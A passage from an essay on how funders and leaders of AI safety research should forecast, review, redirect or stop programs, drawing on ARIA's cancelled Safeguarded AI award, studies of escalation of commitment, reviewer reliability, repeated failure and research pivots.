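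Researchers can prevent this by writing down their own probability of success before they start. They will probably have to pick a smaller result than they would like, since few people can honestly give 70% odds on a major theorem. After several such forecasts, the funder also learns how far to trust the researchers' estimates.

### When a sound program is the wrong bet

A deadline can reverse the ranking of two programs. Suppose the first has a 60% chance of being sound but needs 12 years, and there is a 20% chance that the AI systems it is meant for are at least 12 years away. Its chance of succeeding in time is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The second has only a 30% chance of being sound but needs 4 years, and there is a 70% chance that the systems are at least 4 years away, so its chance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. If success is equally valuable in both cases, the second is the better bet, even though it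 is more likely to be a dead end.

The funder also has to consider what would happen without the grant. Suppose AI companies are working on the second program's problem for their own reasons and have an 18% chance of solving it in time. A grant to the second program then adds only 3 percentage points, while a grant to the slow program, which nobody else will fund, adds 12.

### ARIA cancels an £18 million award

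In November 2025, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, dropped a planned £18 million award, mainly because it expected the same results without the funding. The award was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program on provable safety. The original plan was to use the most capable AI systems, under containment, to produce narrower systems for critical infrastructure, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety in its context of use.

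The program had three parts: software tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered the £18 million to a single nonprofit that would do all the machine learning work until the end of 2027. Applicants had to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere. They could write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organization and up to 10 on the research.

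The call also required a quantitative metric for each of four technical objectives, with a baseline from off-the-shelf tools. Applicants had to predict how each metric would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. This was a good requirement, because improvement that would have happened anyway is not evidence that a grant is useful.

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 28, 2025, David Dalrymple, director of the Safeguarded AI program, said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same in its tests. ARIA had not yet picked a winner, but Dalrymple now thought that general-purpose AI would soon provide many of the abilities the winner would have worked on, making a dedicated team much less valuable.

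Dalrymple mentioned to two colleagues that ARIA would probably select nobody. It had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the application deadline. One of them, chief technology officer Ant Rowstron, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive, Ilan Gur, when they called him.

The other colleague, Nora Ammann, later succeeded Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million to the software tools so that teams can build more of them, faster. According to updates on ARIA's program page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical infrastructure and turned to cybersecurity. It let the existing application projects finish and left the toolmakers' contracts unchanged.

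Dalrymple's forecast has held up well. Less than a year after the interview, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude proved security properties for 123 software libraries. Because ARIA stopped before the contract began, it also avoided having to dismiss a team newly hired at its request.

The applicants had more reason to complain. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, but other applicants bore their own expenses. ARIA could have stated in the call what would lead it to cancel. It now warns, on the *Safeguarded AI* funding page for the new cybersecurity work, that it may make no awards in a given round. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each system they verify, so ARIA will often get evidence from people who did not build the system.

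ARIA redirected the program's funding and restated its goal. It had hoped to build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind verifiable safeguards. Ammann writes that a timely international consensus has become less likely, and the program now aims to make society more resilient. This serves the original purpose only in part, because secure software limits the damage a misaligned AI system can do but does not make the system aligned. ARIA named the assumptions it had given up, so outsiders can judge the change.

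### Letting someone else decide

Dalrymple had designed the program, and somebody else suggested stopping it. Psychologists have reason to think this is common. In 1976 Barry Staw asked about 240 students to imagine that they ran a company's finances. Some chose which of two product lines should get $10 million, and the rest read that another person had chosen. All of them then learned how the two lines had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the lines. Students who had chosen a failing line gave it far more than students who had inherited one, an effect Staw called escalation of commitment.

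Later tests have been less clear. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people. Participants gave more to the line that was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. But Białek and colleagues left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing. Researchers justify their programs in every grant application, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

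FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw's study, lists this failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support.

People also cling to past investments when real rewards are at stake. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020), participants worked to earn a lottery ticket and were then offered a clearly better one in exchange. About 23% kept the worse ticket. Only about a third of this effect came from people's general tendency to value things more once they own them.

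The obvious remedy is to have one person start a project and another decide whether it continues. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for it. They found no support for making failure less risky for the people involved, which is another common recommendation.

Managers can also quit a project too early, and having quit too early or too late in the past may influence their next decision. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that keeping a bad project and dropping a good one had different effects on how strongly the managers later escalated their commitment.

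This is modest evidence for having someone other than a program's leaders decide whether it should continue. MIRI's leaders stopped their own largest program in 2020, so being responsible for a program doesn't always keep people from ending it. But asking someone else to decide takes little effort, as long as that person understands the work.

### How far reviewers agree

An outside decision-maker usually has to rely on expert reviewers, who often disagree. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The four funders' averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below a common threshold of 0.75 for good reliability.

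Single reviewers are much less reliable. Earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite estimated a single reviewer's reliability at between 0.17 and 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and at 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers' scores has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.26, three reviewers reach 0.51, and nine are needed to pass 0.75. Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant to MIRI in 2017 depended mainly on one reviewer.

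Choosing better reviewers would not help much. Reviewers' stable habits, such as always scoring harshly, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Reviewers the funders picked for their expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect small gains from clearer criteria and more structured reviews.

Reviewers are better at recognizing weak work than at picking the best. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82% of cases for the poorer applications, but in only 33 to 35% for the top ones. Part of the gap arose because the range of fundable scores was narrow, so a small difference between two reviewers' scores could leave only one of them in that range.

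Reviewers sometimes agree closely. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement in a large European Union grant scheme, where about three experts scored each proposal separately and then met to discuss it.

All these reviewers were judging proposals, but a program that has run for years also has a record. A funder can therefore ask whether the program has reached its milestone, which simplifying assumptions it has removed since the last review, and whether anyone outside the program has used its results. Reviewers are more likely to agree on these questions than on how promising the work looks, because they can look up the answers.

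### What progress looks like during repeated failure

A program's own failed attempts are another source of evidence. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, studied three very different sets of people who kept trying:

- 139,091 scientists who submitted 776,721 applications for a major type of grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)
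- 253,579 people involved in 58,111 startups, where success meant going public or selling the company at a high price
- 3,178 terrorist organizations that carried out 170,350 attacks, where success meant killing at least one person

In all three sets, Yin and colleagues compared those who eventually succeeded with those who had not succeeded and had stopped trying for at least five years. The two groups had failed about equally often, and their first attempts had been about equally good. But those who later succeeded waited less time before each new attempt, with the wait before the *n*th retry shrinking roughly in proportion to *n*^−γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is one-third, for example, the eighth wait is half as long as the first. Among those who never succeeded, the waits did not get reliably shorter. The groups already differed by the second wait.

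Also, only the eventual winners did better on their second attempt than on their first. This evidence is weaker for science than for the other fields, because an improvement as large as the one among NIH applicants would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. An attempt has many parts, such as a grant application's budget, preliminary data and research plan. For each part, people either reuse the best version from their last *k* attempts or make a new one of random quality, and they are less likely to replace a version that is already good. If *k* is below a threshold, they keep losing good parts and their attempts stop improving. Above the threshold, each attempt builds on the earlier ones and takes less time. In the model, people who stagnate work at least as much as the others, but they spend their effort replacing parts that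 already worked.

Nobody has tested this on theoretical research programs, which make far fewer attempts than grant applicants do. It still suggests using a yearly review to check how much of the last attempt survives in the current one. A team that starts over with a new formalism every two years and keeps none of its earlier lemmas resembles the people who never succeeded. ARC kept the basic method it had invented in 2022 and improved it after restating its goal, which is a better sign.

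### The conditions on Resolution's grant

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution, the nonprofit that now houses the new agent foundations team, shows how a funder can pay in stages without tying the later money to research results. According to Resolution, the base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for grants to others. A further $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

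Those conditions test whether Resolution can grow. Staff and computing power are inputs, as Cyc's millions of assertions were, and Resolution could hire everyone it wants, use all its computers and receive the full $160 million without connecting any theorem to a real AI system.

There are good reasons to give a new organization a large unconditional base of funding. It has no results yet, and capable people are more likely to leave secure jobs for an organization whose funding will last. Hiring is also hard in a field that needs unusual skills. Coefficient Giving may have agreed on research milestones privately, and six weeks is a sensible pace for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. But most of these reasons apply less well to the $52 million, because Resolution should have some results for its funder to examine by the time that money is due.

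Resolution aims either to speed up progress toward higher-confidence alignment or to find evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Both would be valuable, but together they could cover almost any outcome, because even three years without progress would look like evidence that alignment is hard. To prevent this, Resolution could say now what kind of obstacle would count, such as a proof that several reasonable definitions of a safe agent all fail.

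Coefficient Giving could also tie part of the $52 million to a research result. For the agent foundations team, the result might be a criterion for counterfactuals that solves the five-and-ten problem. For theory about neural networks, it might be a prediction about a trained network that an outside group confirms. Resolution says it will seek larger sums from other funders once it has demonstrated success with partly automated theory and experiments. Those funders will also need a definition of success, which would be more credible if Resolution published it before it had the results.

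### What a change of direction costs researchers

When a funder redirects a program, it puts the program's researchers at a disadvantage. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill et al., 2025) measured how far millions of papers were from their authors' earlier work by comparing the journals they cited with those their authors had cited before. About 7% of the closest papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with about 2% of the furthest.

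Continuing the same line of work can also hurt researchers when a whole field changes its methods. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before deep learning took over. They measured persistence by how closely each year's papers resembled the same person's earlier ones. After 2012, more persistent researchers published more papers, but other people cited them less. An increase of one standard deviation in persistence was associated with a drop of about 2.7 points on a 100-point citation ranking.

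That drop is small, and persistence may not have caused it. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent one in each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in citations was too small to distinguish from chance. Two details are still useful for judging programs. The citation penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew, so people who stayed with the old methods had little early warning. The most productive researchers changed direction least, perhaps because they had the most output to lose.

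Together, the two studies suggest that researchers usually lose some influence when they change direction, but that they can lose more by staying once their field has moved on. Both studies measure influence by citations, and a paper can be useful for AI safety without being cited often.

Changing fields sets even beginners back somewhat. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that an average change of field lowered applicants' chance of admission to a PhD program by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. A recommendation from someone in the new field may remove much of this disadvantage, but the main estimate of that benefit was not statistically significant.

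### Advice for researchers, leaders and funders

Researchers should write down the next result they expect, with a date and a probability. In the example above, this makes the difference between an estimate of 3% after three misses and one of 31%. After a failed attempt, they should list what worked and start the next attempt from there, since the people in Yin's data who eventually succeeded seem to have done this. Anyone thinking of leaving a program should first start working with someone in the new area. In Bao's data, the teams that adapted to deep learning took on new collaborators as they adapted, though this doesn't prove that the collaborators were the reason.

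Research leaders should ask a colleague who did not start the program to lead its yearly review. The evidence from Dunegan and colleagues is limited, but ARIA's experience also supports this. Each review should consider stopping immediately, with a specific proposal for what the people would do instead, because even an experienced director may not realize that stopping is possible. Leaders should not be reassured by a steady flow of papers, because the persistent researchers in Bao's data published more than their colleagues while their influence fell. If a program changes direction, its members need a year or two in which nobody judges them by the reception of their first papers in the new area.

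Funders should make later payments depend on a research result, which the published conditions on Resolution's grant don't require. They should ask several reviewers, since a single reviewer's score mostly reflects things other than the quality of the application. The call for proposals should state which outside developments would make them cancel, so that applicants can decide whether a 50-page proposal is worth writing. When a known obstacle is blocking a program, funders should consider funding three people before deciding whether to fund twenty or none.

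### Do stopping rules kill slow science?

The best objection to this advice is that basic research is slow and irregular, so any fixed stopping rule will end programs that would have succeeded. Neural network research would have failed almost any yearly test in the 1970s. Yin's data also support the objection, because people who eventually succeeded had failed as often as people who never succeeded. A rule to stop after a set number of failures would have treated both groups alike. Researchers who know the rule may also choose easy problems to be sure of passing.

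How much harm a stopping rule does depends on how likely a sound program is to meet the milestone each year. If that chance is 30%, a rule that stops programs after three misses in a row ends 86 of 100 unsound programs but also 34 of 100 sound ones, so the objection is right in that case. If the chance is 70%, the rule ends the same 86 unsound programs and only 3 sound ones.

A funder can further reduce the harm to sound programs by shrinking a program to a small team after three missed milestones instead of ending it. Sound programs that missed three would then survive, and the funder could expand them again if a later attempt went better. Neural network research needed this kind of support in 1970. To discourage programs from choosing easy problems as milestones, the funder can have someone outside the program confirm that an unsound program would probably miss the milestone.

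In some basic research, even a sound program can't be expected to reach any particular result within three years. A funder can still reasonably support such work by paying a few salaries and reviewing it every five years. For alignment theory, the funder should first ask whether the answer will come in time for anyone to use it.
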